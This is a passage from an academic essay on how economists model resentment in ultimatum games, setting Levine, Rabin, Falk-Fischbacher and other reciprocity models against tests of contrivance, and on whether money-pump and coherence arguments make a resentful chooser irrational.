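First, the analyst should name the relevant features before seeing the choices. "Insult" is too vague, since almost any refusal could count as a response to one. "The proposer could have offered more than 2" is precise enough to test, and the mini-ultimatum games suggest that it is incomplete. An analyst can then revise the definition, but confirming the revision takes new data, because the choices that prompted it can't also confirm it.

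The function should also have few parameters relative to the number of choices it explains. If each of the four mini-ultimatum games has its own penalty for an insult, the analyst can choose penalties to match any four rejection rates. With a single penalty, multiplied by a measure of unkindness fixed in advance, most sets of rates won't fit. Counting parameters isn't enough, because the function that assigns 1 to the actual history and 0 to all others has no adjustable weights, yet its description of that history contains all the information about the person's choices.

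The third test is whether the function predicts behaviour in new games. Binmore questions the point of attributing a concern for others to people if it doesn't help predict how they will play in future or in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, inexperienced people often cooperate but change their behaviour as they learn, so a function fitted to beginners fails for the same people later. Lehtinen notes that this demand doesn't depend on revealed preference theory, because any sensible scientist should want results that carry over to other circumstances. For a resentful responder, we might estimate the penalty from games with 10 dollars and use it to predict what he does when there are 20 dollars to split, or when a machine picks the split.

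Finally, the analyst should say which choices the function rules out. A function that assigns lower utility to being insulted might rule out accepting 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5 but rejecting it when the alternative was 10/0. It also helps to know how often someone choosing at random would avoid the ruled-out patterns. In the four games, a person who tossed a coin each time would satisfy the fixed ranking of unkindness about 31% of the time (5 in 16), so passing once would be little evidence for the function. Adding more games would make the test harder to pass by luck.

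A function can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. An analyst might claim in advance that a responder refuses low offers only on Tuesdays. This claim uses one feature, needs very few parameters and rules out many choices, but it will probably fail as soon as the responder plays again. A complicated function might have more parameters than we would like and still predict well in games it was never fitted to. In that case, its predictive success should count for more than its complexity.

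A utility function can fail in new games without being contrived. Linear spite has one parameter, depends only on the two payoffs, and predicts that a responder will make the same choice when only the proposer's alternatives change. If a resentful responder chooses differently, linear spite is false for him, whereas the function that rewards only the actual history would have fitted whatever he did.

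## Which models of resentment avoid contrivance?

The spite formula, x − s·y, needs only one change to represent resentment, which is to let the weight on the other person's payoff depend on how that person behaves. Economists call such theories reciprocity models. If w is the weight, which can now be positive or negative, accepting 2 dollars out of 10 is worth 2 + 8w to the responder, so he refuses when w is below −0.25.

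This change also makes contrivance easy, because an analyst who could choose a new w after seeing each decision could represent any pattern of refusals. A model can rule out some patterns only if it determines w from something other than the refusal. Economists have used the proposer's apparent character, her intentions, and the other offers she could have made.

### Resenting a kind of person

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives every person i a coefficient of altruism aᵢ between −1 and 1. Altruists have a positive coefficient, selfish people have zero, and spiteful people have a negative one. The weight that person i puts on person j's payoff is

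w = (aᵢ + L·aⱼ)/(1 + L)

where L, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about the other person's type. If L is 0, the weight is fixed and the formula reduces to linear spite or altruism.

Suppose a mildly spiteful responder has an aᵢ of −0.2, and L is 0.5. If the proposer seems hostile, with an aⱼ of −0.9, the responder's weight on her payoff is (−0.2 − 0.45)/1.5, or about −0.43. Accepting 2 dollars out of 10 is then worth 2 − 0.43 × 8, or about −1.5, so he refuses. If she seems kind, with an aⱼ of 0.3, his weight is about −0.03 and accepting is worth about 1.7, so he accepts.

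The responder can't observe aⱼ, so he has to infer it from the proposer's offer. Low offers come mostly from spiteful people, so he has reason to treat a low offer as evidence of spite. Once the analyst specifies how common each type is, game theorists can solve this as an ordinary game with private information.

Levine estimated the coefficients from ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, using only the last of ten rounds. About 28% of proposers demanded roughly $5 of the $10 for themselves, 52% demanded $6 and 20% demanded $7. Responders accepted all of the $5 demands, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 demands. He assumed that each demand came from a different type of person, altruistic, normal or spiteful, and that responders had the same mix of types as proposers.

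A fixed weight w on the other player's payoff can't explain how people behave as both proposers and responders. To produce the 65% acceptance rate, the normal type has to be indifferent about accepting a $7 demand, so 3 + 7w = 0 and w = −3/7. Allowing for rejection, a proposer with this weight gets an expected utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and only 3.43 from demanding $6. She should therefore demand $7, but the normal type demanded $6. People seem more spiteful when they respond than when they propose. This evidence against fixed spite doesn't depend on changing the proposer's alternatives.

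If L is above zero, the conflict disappears. A normal responder can infer from a $7 demand that the proposer is spiteful, so he can treat her harshly without being very spiteful himself. L must be between 0.22 and 0.58 to fit the data. From the values that fit, Levine chose 0.45 for L, −0.9 for the spiteful type and −0.22 for the normal type, a choice he admits was somewhat arbitrary.

Levine then applied the same numbers to other games. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to take most of a pot of money or to pass, which doubles the pot. At the last move, a player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other player gets $6.40. Of the players who got that far, 18% passed, from which Levine calculated a coefficient of 0.29 for the altruistic type. That left no free parameters for the earlier moves. Players' choices there cost them an average of about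 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices according to the model. Under a model of selfish players, the average loss was 14.5 cents.

The model also has to work where selfishness already explains behaviour. In a market experiment, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them, and by the seventh round the price had always reached $9.95 or $10. Levine shows that the coefficients needn't affect this outcome. A spiteful buyer who bids low doesn't stop the seller from trading with someone else, so he only loses his own chance of a profit.

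The results for public goods are more mixed. In four versions of an experiment, players could contribute tokens to a common pool. With a single altruistic type at 0.29, nobody should contribute in two versions, and 28% of players should contribute everything in the other two. Total contributions were what they would have been if 0%, 7%, 29% and 24% of players had contributed everything and the rest had contributed nothing. But most contributors gave only some of their tokens, which the linear formula rules out unless they were exactly indifferent.

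Because the formula always puts a weight below 1 on another person's dollar, it also implies that nobody gives money away in a dictator game, but many people do. In a public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, players could be spiteful, but very few were. Levine regards this as evidence that retaliation involves more than learning what sort of person the other player is.

The mini-ultimatum games support the same conclusion. With Levine's values, altruistic responders always accept 8/2 and spiteful ones always refuse it. Normal responders refuse it only if the proposers who pick it have an average coefficient below about −0.32. When the proposer has no choice, her offer reveals nothing about her, so responders use the population average of −0.21. This is above −0.32, so only the spiteful 20% should refuse, which is close to the actual 18%.

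But the model also predicts a 20% refusal rate when the alternative is 10/0, because even a spiteful proposer does better with 8/2 than by demanding everything and almost certainly being refused. The responder therefore still learns nothing about the proposer from an 8/2 offer, yet the actual refusal rate fell to 9%. When the alternative is 5/5, the prediction depends on the equilibrium: 20% of responders refuse if every type of proposer picks 8/2, and 72% refuse if only spiteful proposers pick it. The actual figure was 44%.

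In Levine's model, a responder resents a proposer for being a greedy person rather than for making a greedy offer. An experimenter could test this by telling responders how a proposer behaved in an earlier dictator game, then checking whether they reject a low offer from someone who was greedy in that game even when she had no choice about the offer.

### Resenting an intention

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, makes the weight depend on whether the other person is trying to help or hurt. To measure this, he compares what she means to give with an "equitable payoff". This is halfway between the most and the least that the other player could get from her efficient options, meaning those where she couldn't give one player more without giving the other less. Her kindness is the amount she means to give minus the equitable payoff, divided by the range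 of payoffs she could have given him. A player's utility is

U = own payoff + (her kindness to him) × (1 + his kindness to her)

If he believes that she is unkind, the product is larger when he is unkind too.

Rabin's theory treats players as choosing their strategies simultaneously, so it can allow someone to plan to cooperate even after the other player has defected. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, adapt the idea to games in which players take turns and update their beliefs after each move. They don't divide kindness by the range of payoffs, and their utility function for two players is

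U = own payoff + Y × (his kindness to her) × (her kindness to him)

where Y, which is zero or positive, measures how much he cares about reciprocity. The effective weight on her payoff is w = Y × (her kindness to him).

In the mini-ultimatum game with an alternative of 5/5, suppose the proposer picks 8/2 and expects the responder to accept, so she means to give him 2. The equitable payoff is halfway between 2 and 5, or 3.5, so her kindness is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. He puts a weight of −1.5Y on her payoff, so he refuses if Y is above 1/6.

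Suppose instead he thinks she expected him to refuse. He would then believe she meant to leave him with nothing when she could have given him 5. The equitable payoff falls to 2.5, her kindness is −2.5, and he refuses if Y is above 1/10. A responder with a Y of 1/8 therefore accepts in the first case and refuses in the second. The money, the proposer's alternatives and his own character are the same in both cases, so his choice changes only because of his belief about what she expected him to do.

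This is why an observer can't recover such a utility function from choices alone. A refusal might come from someone with a Y of 1/8 who thinks the proposer expected a refusal, or from someone with a Y of 1/5 who thinks she expected him to accept. If the analyst may choose the belief after seeing this responder's decision, the model can explain either a refusal or an acceptance.

Rabin gives a general argument that no payoffs defined only over actions can replace these beliefs. In his example, a man and a woman each choose between opera and boxing. If both choose opera, he gets 2X and she gets X. If both choose boxing, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose different events, both get nothing.

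Suppose she goes to the boxing and he thinks she expects him there. She isn't trying to hurt him, so he strictly prefers boxing. Now suppose she still goes to the boxing, but he thinks she expects him at the opera. He concludes that she is giving up her own payoff to hurt him. Boxing is then worth X − 1 to him and opera is worth 0, so he strictly prefers opera when X is below 1. Her action is the same in both cases, so a utility function over actions would have to rank boxing both above and below opera.

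This is the same kind of contradiction that refusals of 8/2 created for a function of payoffs, and the same kind of redescription removes it. Rabin mentions Van Kolpin's proposal to treat beliefs as additional parts of players' strategies, so that conventional game theory applies again. But the analyst still has to find out what the players believed.

One solution is to ask people what they believe. In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) asked participants in a mini-ultimatum game and a turn-based prisoner's dilemma what they expected each other to do and believe. About 80% of first movers made the choice that earned them the most money, the choice that was best according to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, or a choice that was both. This is a generous measure of the theory's success because it includes choices that selfishness explains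 equally well. The remaining first movers were almost always kinder than the theory allows. Second movers, who had something to reciprocate, behaved largely as the theory predicts. But participants' beliefs were systematically wrong in the mini-ultimatum game, whereas the theory's equilibrium requires them to be correct.

With beliefs held fixed, the theory rules out some behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, the second player must defect whenever the first player has defected, whatever they both believed at the start. If the first player cooperates, a second player with a Y above 1 must cooperate and one with a Y below 0.5 must defect. The first player's behaviour is less predictable. When both players care enough about reciprocity, cooperation and defection are both possible in equilibrium, because each player can justify being unkind by expecting the other to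 be unkind.

The theories also differ in their predictions about stakes. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the money term in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula grows tenfold, but the product of the two kindness terms grows a hundredfold, so a responder should become more willing to refuse a given percentage of the sum. Rabin's kindness terms don't grow with the stakes, so in his model money eventually outweighs resentment. In Levine's formula, the stakes make no difference. Castillo and colleagues' responders demanded a smaller share of $60 than of $36, which favours Rabin's model, although the two sums are not far apart.

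### Comparing the offer with its alternatives

Falk and Fischbacher combine intentions with a dislike of unequal payoffs. In a mini-ultimatum game, the unkindness of an offer is how far it leaves the responder behind the proposer, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. If the proposer keeps 8 and offers 2, the responder is 6 behind. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without falling behind the responder. If every alternative gave the responder 2 or less, the factor is ε, a personal parameter for how much the responder minds unintended inequality.

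In an intermediate case, she could have given him more only by ending up with less than him. The factor starts at 1 and falls as her sacrifice grows, but never below ε. For example, if the alternative is 3/4, she would be 1 behind him instead of 6 ahead, so the factor is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, unless ε is higher.

Refusing an unkind offer gives the responder a psychological benefit equal to the offer's unkindness, times the amount he takes from the proposer by refusing, times his concern for reciprocity. Suppose the proposer offers 8/2, keeping 8 for herself, and his concern for reciprocity is 0.1. If she could have offered 5/5, the unkindness is 6, the difference between their shares, so refusing is worth 0.1 × 6 × 8 = 4.8. This is more than the 2 he gives up, so he refuses. If she had no choice, the unkindness is multiplied by ε. With ε = 0.2, refusing is worth only 0.96, so he accepts.

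The models measure unkindness so differently that the four original mini-ultimatum games can separate them. The table assumes that the proposer expects the responder to accept:

| The proposer's alternative | Actual rejections of 8/2 | Kindness in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Kindness in Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −3 | −6ε |
| 8/2 again | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
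| 10/0 | 9% | +1 | −6ε |

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure makes 8/2 most unkind when the alternative is 2/8, because the responder could have received the most in that game. It doesn't account for the small share the proposer would have had to take. It also implies that nobody refuses in the last two games. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger deliberately left out concerns about unequal payoffs to isolate reciprocity, so some refusals in those games needn't count against their account of resentment. How the measure orders the first two games is a more serious problem.

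Falk and Fischbacher's measure correctly puts the 5/5 game first but doesn't distinguish the other three. Since they helped run this experiment, games that other researchers designed are a better test of their formula.

An online experiment with students at the University of Hamburg provides one. Its 427 responders each decided whether to accept 8/2 in twelve mini-ultimatum games. In seven of them the proposer chose between two splits, and these are the results for five of the seven:

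| The proposer's alternative | Rejections of 8/2 | Kindness in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Intention factor in Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 57% | −1.5 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 54% | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 49% | −1 | at least 5/6 |
| 8/2 again | 36% | 0 | ε |
| a split worse for the responder | 32% | positive | ε |

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure predicts that responders will refuse 8/2 more often when the alternative is 3/4 than when it is 4/3, but they refused it less often. About a third also refused in the two games where the theory predicts no refusals. The intention factor does better, since rejection rates fall as it falls, but it doesn't fit one result. In another game, the proposer would have had to sacrifice much more than in the 3/4 game to treat the responder better. This should have made 8/2 more excusable, but 48% refused it, almost exactly the same proportion as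 in the 3/4 game.

Both measures did worse in the other five games, where the proposer had four splits to choose from. The intention factor was 1 in all five because the proposer always had at least one fairer option. The rejection rates should therefore have been equal, but they were about 50% and 48% in two of the games and between 59% and 62% in the other three. Responders seem to judge an offer against the whole set of alternatives, not just the best one.

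The experimenters also compared each person's twelve decisions with the theories' predictions. Each theory ranks the games by how unkind 8/2 is, so anyone who refuses in one game should also refuse in every game where the offer is at least as unkind. This allows only five of the 4,096 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. Of the 427 responders, 220 (52%) fitted one of Falk and Fischbacher's patterns exactly, compared with 114 (27%) for Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's. Matching the nearest pattern would have required changing an average of 0.48 decisions per person under Falk and Fischbacher's theory and 1.47 under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's.

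The 52% overstates the evidence for resentment, although someone tossing a coin would match one of Falk and Fischbacher's five patterns only about 0.1% of the time. Two of those patterns are accepting 8/2 every time and refusing it every time, and a fixed utility function over payoffs also fits people who do either. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory rules out refusing every time, which accounts for much of its lower score. Refusing also cost responders little, because the experimenters paid only 43 of them, for one randomly chosen game each.

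After seeing these results, the experimenters proposed a new measure of intentions, which compares the offer with the median of the available offers. The new measure predicts the split between the two groups of four-option games, and 48% of responders fit it exactly, which is not significantly different from 52%. But the experimenters designed it to explain that split, so the same data can't confirm it.

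### From axioms to weights

The models so far start with a formula. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, start with assumptions about preferences and derive the weight. In addition to selfish preferences over outcomes, each player has a ranking of his own strategies for each strategy the opponent might use. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies two further conditions:

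- Independence: if he prefers one strategy to another, he still prefers it when he mixes both with the same third strategy in the same proportions.
- Self-interest: between two strategies that give the opponent the same selfish utility, he prefers the one that gives him more.

Self-interest implies that he is indifferent between two strategies if both players get the same from each. Only the two players' utilities can therefore affect his ranking, and independence makes their effect linear. It follows, by a theorem that John Harsanyi first used to study social welfare, that he ranks his strategies by

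own utility + w × opponent's utility

where w can be different for each of the opponent's strategies and for each game.

This allows resentment but doesn't require it, since w could also fall when the opponent is kind. Segal and Sobel therefore add an axiom called Reciprocal Altruism. Suppose a player is indifferent between an outcome that gives him 2 and his opponent 8 and one that gives both of them nothing. If the opponent switches to a nicer strategy that still lets him choose between those outcomes, he must prefer the first, which gives her more. With this axiom and some technical conditions, they prove that w is higher for one of the opponent's strategies than for another exactly when the player considers the first strategy nicer.

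The theorem shows which choices an observer would have to see to infer the weight w. A responder who can only accept or refuse an 8/2 split reveals only whether w is above or below −0.25. To measure w more precisely, the experimenter has to offer him other trade-offs after the same treatment by the proposer. If he then refuses to pay 1 dollar to take 3 dollars away from her but pays 1 dollar to take away 2, his choices contradict the formula, whatever his reasons for disliking her.

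The theorem doesn't provide the ranking of niceness. Segal and Sobel assume that niceness depends only on the payoffs that the opponent's strategy makes available to the player, such as the highest or lowest. In all four mini-ultimatum games, the 8/2 offer lets the responder have either 2 or nothing, so by this standard it is equally nice in each game. The weight may still vary between games, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will be lowest when the alternative is 5/5. An analyst could add a ranking that takes the alternative offers into account, but would have to justify it separately.

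Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008), in *Revealed Altruism*, define generosity without assuming a linear formula. One set of preferences is "more altruistic than" another if, at every pair of payoffs, a person with the first set would give up at least as much of his own money for the other person to get one more dollar as he would with the second. For someone spiteful, being more altruistic means being willing to pay less to destroy the other person's money. A person's preferences can be more altruistic on one occasion than on another.

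They call one set of options that the first player can give the second "more generous than" another if it raises the second player's maximum payoff and raises the first player's by no more than that. A 5/5 offer is more generous than 8/2 because the responder can get 3 more and the proposer gets 3 less. By the same test, 8/2 is more generous than 10/0.

The central axiom is that a more generous choice by the first player makes the second player more altruistic. This rules out a second player who would pay more to help the first after a less generous choice. Under a further axiom, the effect is stronger when the first player changes the situation than when she leaves it alone. Cox and colleagues find support for these ideas in data from investment games, dictator games, a carrot-and-stick game and games about competing firms.

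The theory has no parameters to adjust, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. If the proposer moves from 8/2 to 12/3, the responder gains 1 and the proposer gains 4, so neither offer is more generous than the other. The definition also treats both 5/5 and 2/8 as more generous than 8/2, but it doesn't imply that passing over 5/5 is worse than passing over 2/8, so it can't explain why responders refused 8/2 more often when the alternative was 5/5.

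### Are any of these models contrived?

Each of these models is based on a feature of the situation that could matter before anyone refuses an offer, and each rules out some behaviour, so none is contrived in the way that a utility function rewarding only a person's actual history is. How well each model passes the four tests of contrivance depends mostly on how much freedom the analyst has in applying the model.

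Levine's model predicts best. He estimated a few parameters from two games and applied them to others with some success. Its main weakness is that an analyst who can choose the equilibrium after seeing the data can explain refusal rates as different as 20% and 72%. The model also can't explain why responders refuse less often when the proposer's alternative is 10/0 than when the proposer has no choice, but an error like this shows that the parameters limit what the model can predict.

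The theories of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger need measured beliefs. If experimenters ask participants what they expect before they choose, the theories' predictions can be tested, and several have failed. Without that evidence, an analyst can explain a refusal by changing the assumed beliefs about beliefs, just as a careless analyst can explain one by assigning "2 after an insult".

Falk and Fischbacher's model describes refusals of 8/2 more accurately than Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, but it needs another personal parameter and a list of separate cases for the intention factor. These additions are still modest, since the model allows only five patterns out of 4,096. Its predictions in the four-option games were wrong, which was possible only because the model rules some behavior out. If economists keep adding cases to the list after each failure, the model will become contrived,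 even though the original version was not.

Segal and Sobel's axioms provide a framework for models of resentment. They limit how a player trades off the two payoffs after a given treatment, but an analyst who ranked the treatments by niceness after seeing the refusals could still lower w, the weight on the other player's payoff, wherever that was needed to explain a refusal. The ordering that Cox and colleagues use doesn't give the analyst this choice. Their theory is the least contrived of these, but it is also the one that most often makes no prediction.

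In all of these models, resentment affects choices through the other person's payoff, so none can explain the refusals in the impunity game. In Segal and Sobel's model, such a refusal directly violates self-interest. An analyst could add a separate disutility from accepting money from someone who has been unfair, which would allow a responder to refuse even when he can't punish the proposer. To avoid contrivance, the analyst would have to estimate this disutility in impunity games and then use it to predict how much more often people refuse when refusing also hurts the proposer.

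## Is a resentful chooser irrational?

No utility function over payoffs can represent the choices of a responder who refuses 2 dollars from someone who could have offered 5 but accepts 2 dollars from someone who couldn't. If economists describe his options only by their payoffs, his choices are irrational in the technical sense. In everyday usage, though, calling him irrational is a criticism that suggests he is making a mistake by his own standards, and technical irrationality doesn't establish that.

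A utility function can perfectly represent the choices of Rubinstein and Salant's chooser, even though he always picks whatever makes him least happy. No utility function fits the resentful responder's choices, but he may get what he wants every time, since he wants the money in one game and wants to turn it down in the other. To show that he is making a mistake, a critic has to point to something the responder himself would regret.

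### Paying to go in circles

He might regret a loss he could have avoided. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She ends up with the mushroom slice she would have had anyway, and one penny less.

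This is a money pump. Yudkowsky presents it as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", which link having consistent values to not defeating oneself. In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges.

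A resentful person looks a little like Alice, because how much he will pay to take money away from someone depends on how that person has treated him. Suppose a machine is set to pay him 2 dollars and a colleague 8 dollars tomorrow. The colleague insults him, and he pays a cent to switch the machine off. She then apologises, and he pays another cent to switch it back on, so he has spent two cents to return the machine to its original setting.

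But unlike the pizza eater, the insulted man never had cyclic preferences. He wanted one thing after the insult and another after the apology. The philosopher Arif Ahmed discusses a similar case in the manuscript *Rational choice*. A man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but he does care once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he accepts some extra pain on Tuesday to avoid a slightly smaller amount on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he moves most of the extra pain back to Wednesday, ending up with slightly more pain on both days than he started with. Ahmed argues that if this shows that anything is irrational, it is the combination of the man's Monday and Tuesday preferences, not either set alone. The insulted man changed his mind because of an apology, which is a more sensible reason than the arrival of Tuesday.

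Gustafsson (2022) defends money-pump arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He requires the victim to know every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more needn't be a sign of irrationality. If the insulted man had known that the apology was coming and that he would then switch the machine back on, he could have kept both cents.

The pizza eater can also escape the simple money pump by thinking ahead, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. Suppose she starts with the onion slice. She can pay a penny to keep it and end the trading. If she refuses, she can swap it for pineapple, and if she refuses that too, she can swap it for mushroom.

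She knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers mushroom to onion. The second offer is therefore really a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and she would take pineapple. That makes the first offer a choice between pineapple and onion minus a penny. If she prefers onion to pineapple by more than a penny, she pays, although she could have kept the onion for free by refusing all three offers.

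### What the coherence theorems leave open

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines whether such arguments show that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His discussion also applies to people. According to the relevant theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) behaves as if they maximise expected utility. The theorem isn't about losing money, so to show that anyone who violates an axiom loses out, we also need a money-pump argument for each axiom.

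Bales points out that nobody has an argument showing that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. A proud man could violate this axiom by preferring 2 dollars for sure to any gamble between 3 dollars and a public insult, however unlikely the insult. If he held such a gamble, he would pay a cent to remove the risk of the insult, whether that risk was 10% or 0.01%. He gets a lower risk for his money, so he hasn't accepted a guaranteed loss, though the payment may seem excessive.

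Completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, is also disputed. Suppose a man can't decide whether 51 dollars from someone who insulted him is better or worse than walking away, and he has the same difficulty with 50 dollars. He might give up the 51 dollars to walk away, then change course and take 50, losing a dollar. But his preferences don't force him to do this, and he can avoid it by remembering what he has turned down and never accepting anything worse. Bales reports that the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any money pump can establish completeness for AI systems, but Bales suspects that one can when the aim is to model their behaviour.

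Even if all four arguments worked, they wouldn't show that a person should care only about payoffs. Yudkowsky says that coherence doesn't determine what anyone should value. If a responder consistently ranks "2 dollars after an insult" below getting nothing and "2 dollars without an insult" above it, his preferences contain no cycle to exploit. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument needs outcomes that can occur in the right sequence of offers. Such a sequence is easy to arrange with pizza, but nobody can offer the responder 2 dollars without an insult once he has been insulted.

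Bales doubts that avoiding money pumps matters much in practice, since a weakness that nobody exploits does no harm. Many companies have boards that decide by majority vote, even though such boards can have cyclic preferences. People with perfectly consistent preferences can still be threatened or deceived. Someone who wants a resentful man to walk out of a negotiation, for example, can insult him. Gustafsson considers preferences irrational if they would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely, so he would reply that practical harm isn't the issue.

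### Would he have chosen this at the start?

Ahmed wants a test whose verdict would matter to the person who fails it. He imagines someone making a sequence of decisions in which the outcome depends only on their own choices. The person is rational if every such sequence leads to an outcome they would have accepted in a direct choice from everything available at the start. In symbols, the condition is

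C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every sequence T

where T* is the set of all outcomes available in T, C(T*) is the set the person would accept in a direct choice among them, and C*(T) is the set they might actually reach.

For example, a guest at a party always prefers more wine when he compares two amounts, but he would choose one glass if he could pick any amount from none to two. The host offers him a glass and, if he accepts, a second. Once he has accepted the first, he will accept the second, so he ends up with either none or two. If he could foresee his own behaviour, he would accept an offer from the host beforehand to limit him to one glass. Ahmed regards this willingness to be bound as another sign that something is wrong by the guest's own standards.

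The guest violates condition alpha, since he picks one glass from the full menu but not when "none" is removed. One might expect every violation of alpha to fail the test, but Ahmed shows that some pass. These two choosers, from his examples, differ only in what they accept from the full menu:

| Menu | First chooser | Second chooser |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a or b | a |
| a, b | a | a |
| a, c | c | c |
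| b, c | b | b |
| Satisfies alpha? | no | no |
| Passes Ahmed's test? | yes | no |

The first chooser violates alpha because b is acceptable from all three options but not from a and b alone. With all three available, the only outcome they want to avoid is c. If we split the three options into smaller menus, at least one menu must contain b. This chooser takes a or b from any menu that contains b, so they can always avoid c by picking that menu first.

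The second chooser accepts only a from the full menu. If we first offer them a choice between the menus {a, c} and {b, c}, they will end up with c from the first or b from the second. Either way, they don't get a, although they could have taken it from {a, c}.

Both choosers have the pizza eater's cycle, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, so the cycle can't be what makes the second one fail. Ahmed concludes that cyclic preferences are odd but not always irrational, because we may have no argument that would persuade the first chooser to give them up.

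This conflicts with Gustafsson's conclusion. Suppose the pizza eater would accept any of the three slices at the start, but not the onion slice minus a penny. By Ahmed's standard, she can refuse to pay the penny because whatever she then ends up with will be acceptable. Gustafsson calls this approach self-regulation and thinks his argument for reasoning backwards from the last offer still applies to her. He also constructs a more complicated pump that uses chance events and would make her pay anyway. Ahmed's main definition doesn't cover chance events, although he sketches an extension that does.

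### An insult on the menu

Suppose a man would rather take 2 dollars than walk away with nothing. If the person offering the money adds that he can have 3 dollars for begging on his knees, the man walks away. Let S be the 2-dollar offer, W walking away and I the insulting 3-dollar offer. He chooses S from {S, W} but W from {S, W, I}.

This violates alpha, because he no longer chooses W when I is removed. In Ahmed's test, he first chooses between two menus, {S, W} and {S, I}. He takes the 2 dollars if he picks {S, W}, and either takes the 2 dollars or begs for 3 if he picks {S, I}. He fails the test because he never walks away, which is the only option he would have chosen from all three. Like the guest at the party, he would be glad if someone made him walk away at the start.

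The same method works for every violation of alpha in which the chooser accepts only one option from the larger menu. Call the larger menu B and the chosen option x. Since the person violates alpha, there is a smaller menu A that is contained in B and includes x, but from which they don't choose x. Offer them a first choice between two menus:

- A, from which they choose something other than x;
- B without x, from which they can't choose x.

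Together these menus contain every option in B, since x is in A and everything else is in the second menu. So x was available at the start and was the only outcome the person would have accepted, but neither menu leads to it. The person therefore fails Ahmed's test. For the insulted man, A is {S, W} and B without x is {S, I}.

The proof fails if he finds more than one option on the full menu acceptable. Suppose the invitation to beg makes walking away acceptable to him, but he would still be willing to take the 2 dollars. If he would choose S from {S, W} and W from {W, I}, he passes the test, because he can always avoid begging. He passes even if he would beg for 3 dollars when the only alternative was 2, which would make him exactly like the first chooser in the table. His response to an insult is therefore easier to defend by this standard if the insult makes refusing acceptable than if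 it makes refusing the only acceptable choice.

We can't apply the test directly to the mini-ultimatum games, because a responder who refuses 8/2 in one game and accepts it in another has no choice function over payoffs. But if we treat "2 after an insult" and "2 without an insult" as different outcomes, and he ranks the outcomes consistently, his choices satisfy both alpha and beta, the condition that governs ties. Ahmed proves that a person's choices among outcomes are rational if they satisfy both conditions.

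### Remembering the insult

The man who was invited to beg can reply that he already knew begging was an option when he chose between the two menus. If he picks {S, W}, he can no longer beg, but he remembers the invitation, so he walks away from the 2 dollars, which is the outcome he wanted from the start.

Ahmed's definitions rule out this reply. He defines each decision point only by the options that follow from it, so choosing from {S, W} after an invitation to beg is the same decision as choosing from {S, W} when nobody has mentioned begging. The man has to make the same choice in both cases, whatever he remembers.

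We can include his memory by changing the outcomes instead. Once he has heard the invitation, every option comes after an insult, so we relabel the options S′, W′ and I′. He chooses W′ both from all three and from {S′, W′}. He chose S over W only when nobody had insulted him, and those now count as different outcomes. His choices therefore no longer violate alpha, and he passes the test if his remaining choices are also consistent.

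Like other redescriptions, this one clears him of irrationality only if he really does remember. An experimenter could check by making the invitation, withdrawing it and then offering him a choice between 2 dollars and nothing. If he takes the money, he objected to the insulting option being available, and Ahmed's criticism applies. If he refuses it, he was responding to what the other person had done, and the original description of his options was incomplete.

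A similar issue arises for Gustafsson, who assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still be reached. He calls this decision-tree separability. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that he seems to assume people have no memory, but separability allows people to remember options they can no longer reach. It only requires that those options not affect which of the remaining ones it is rational to choose.

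A responder who refuses 2 dollars because the proposer could have offered 5 doesn't violate separability if he cares about being insulted, even though he can no longer get the 5. Gustafsson defines an outcome as a description of everything the person cares about, so the outcome this responder refuses is "2 after an insult", which he can still get.

Gustafsson does restrict which differences between outcomes count. Under his rule, which is close to Broome's, we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. He thinks it is irrational to care whether one paid for something one could have kept for free, so the pizza eater can't defend her choices by saying that she minds this. But he accepts that a person may care about being a coward, as Maurice did when he preferred mountaineering to staying at home. Gustafsson's rule, like Broome's,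 seems to let a person care about an insult, so it gives us no clear reason to call resentment irrational.

### Does it pay to be known for refusing?

The defence of the resentful responder so far has been that he gets what he wants. He might also get more money, since a proposer who believes he will refuse anything under 4 dollars offers him 4. If she would otherwise have offered 1, his readiness to refuse earns him 3 dollars without his having to refuse anything.

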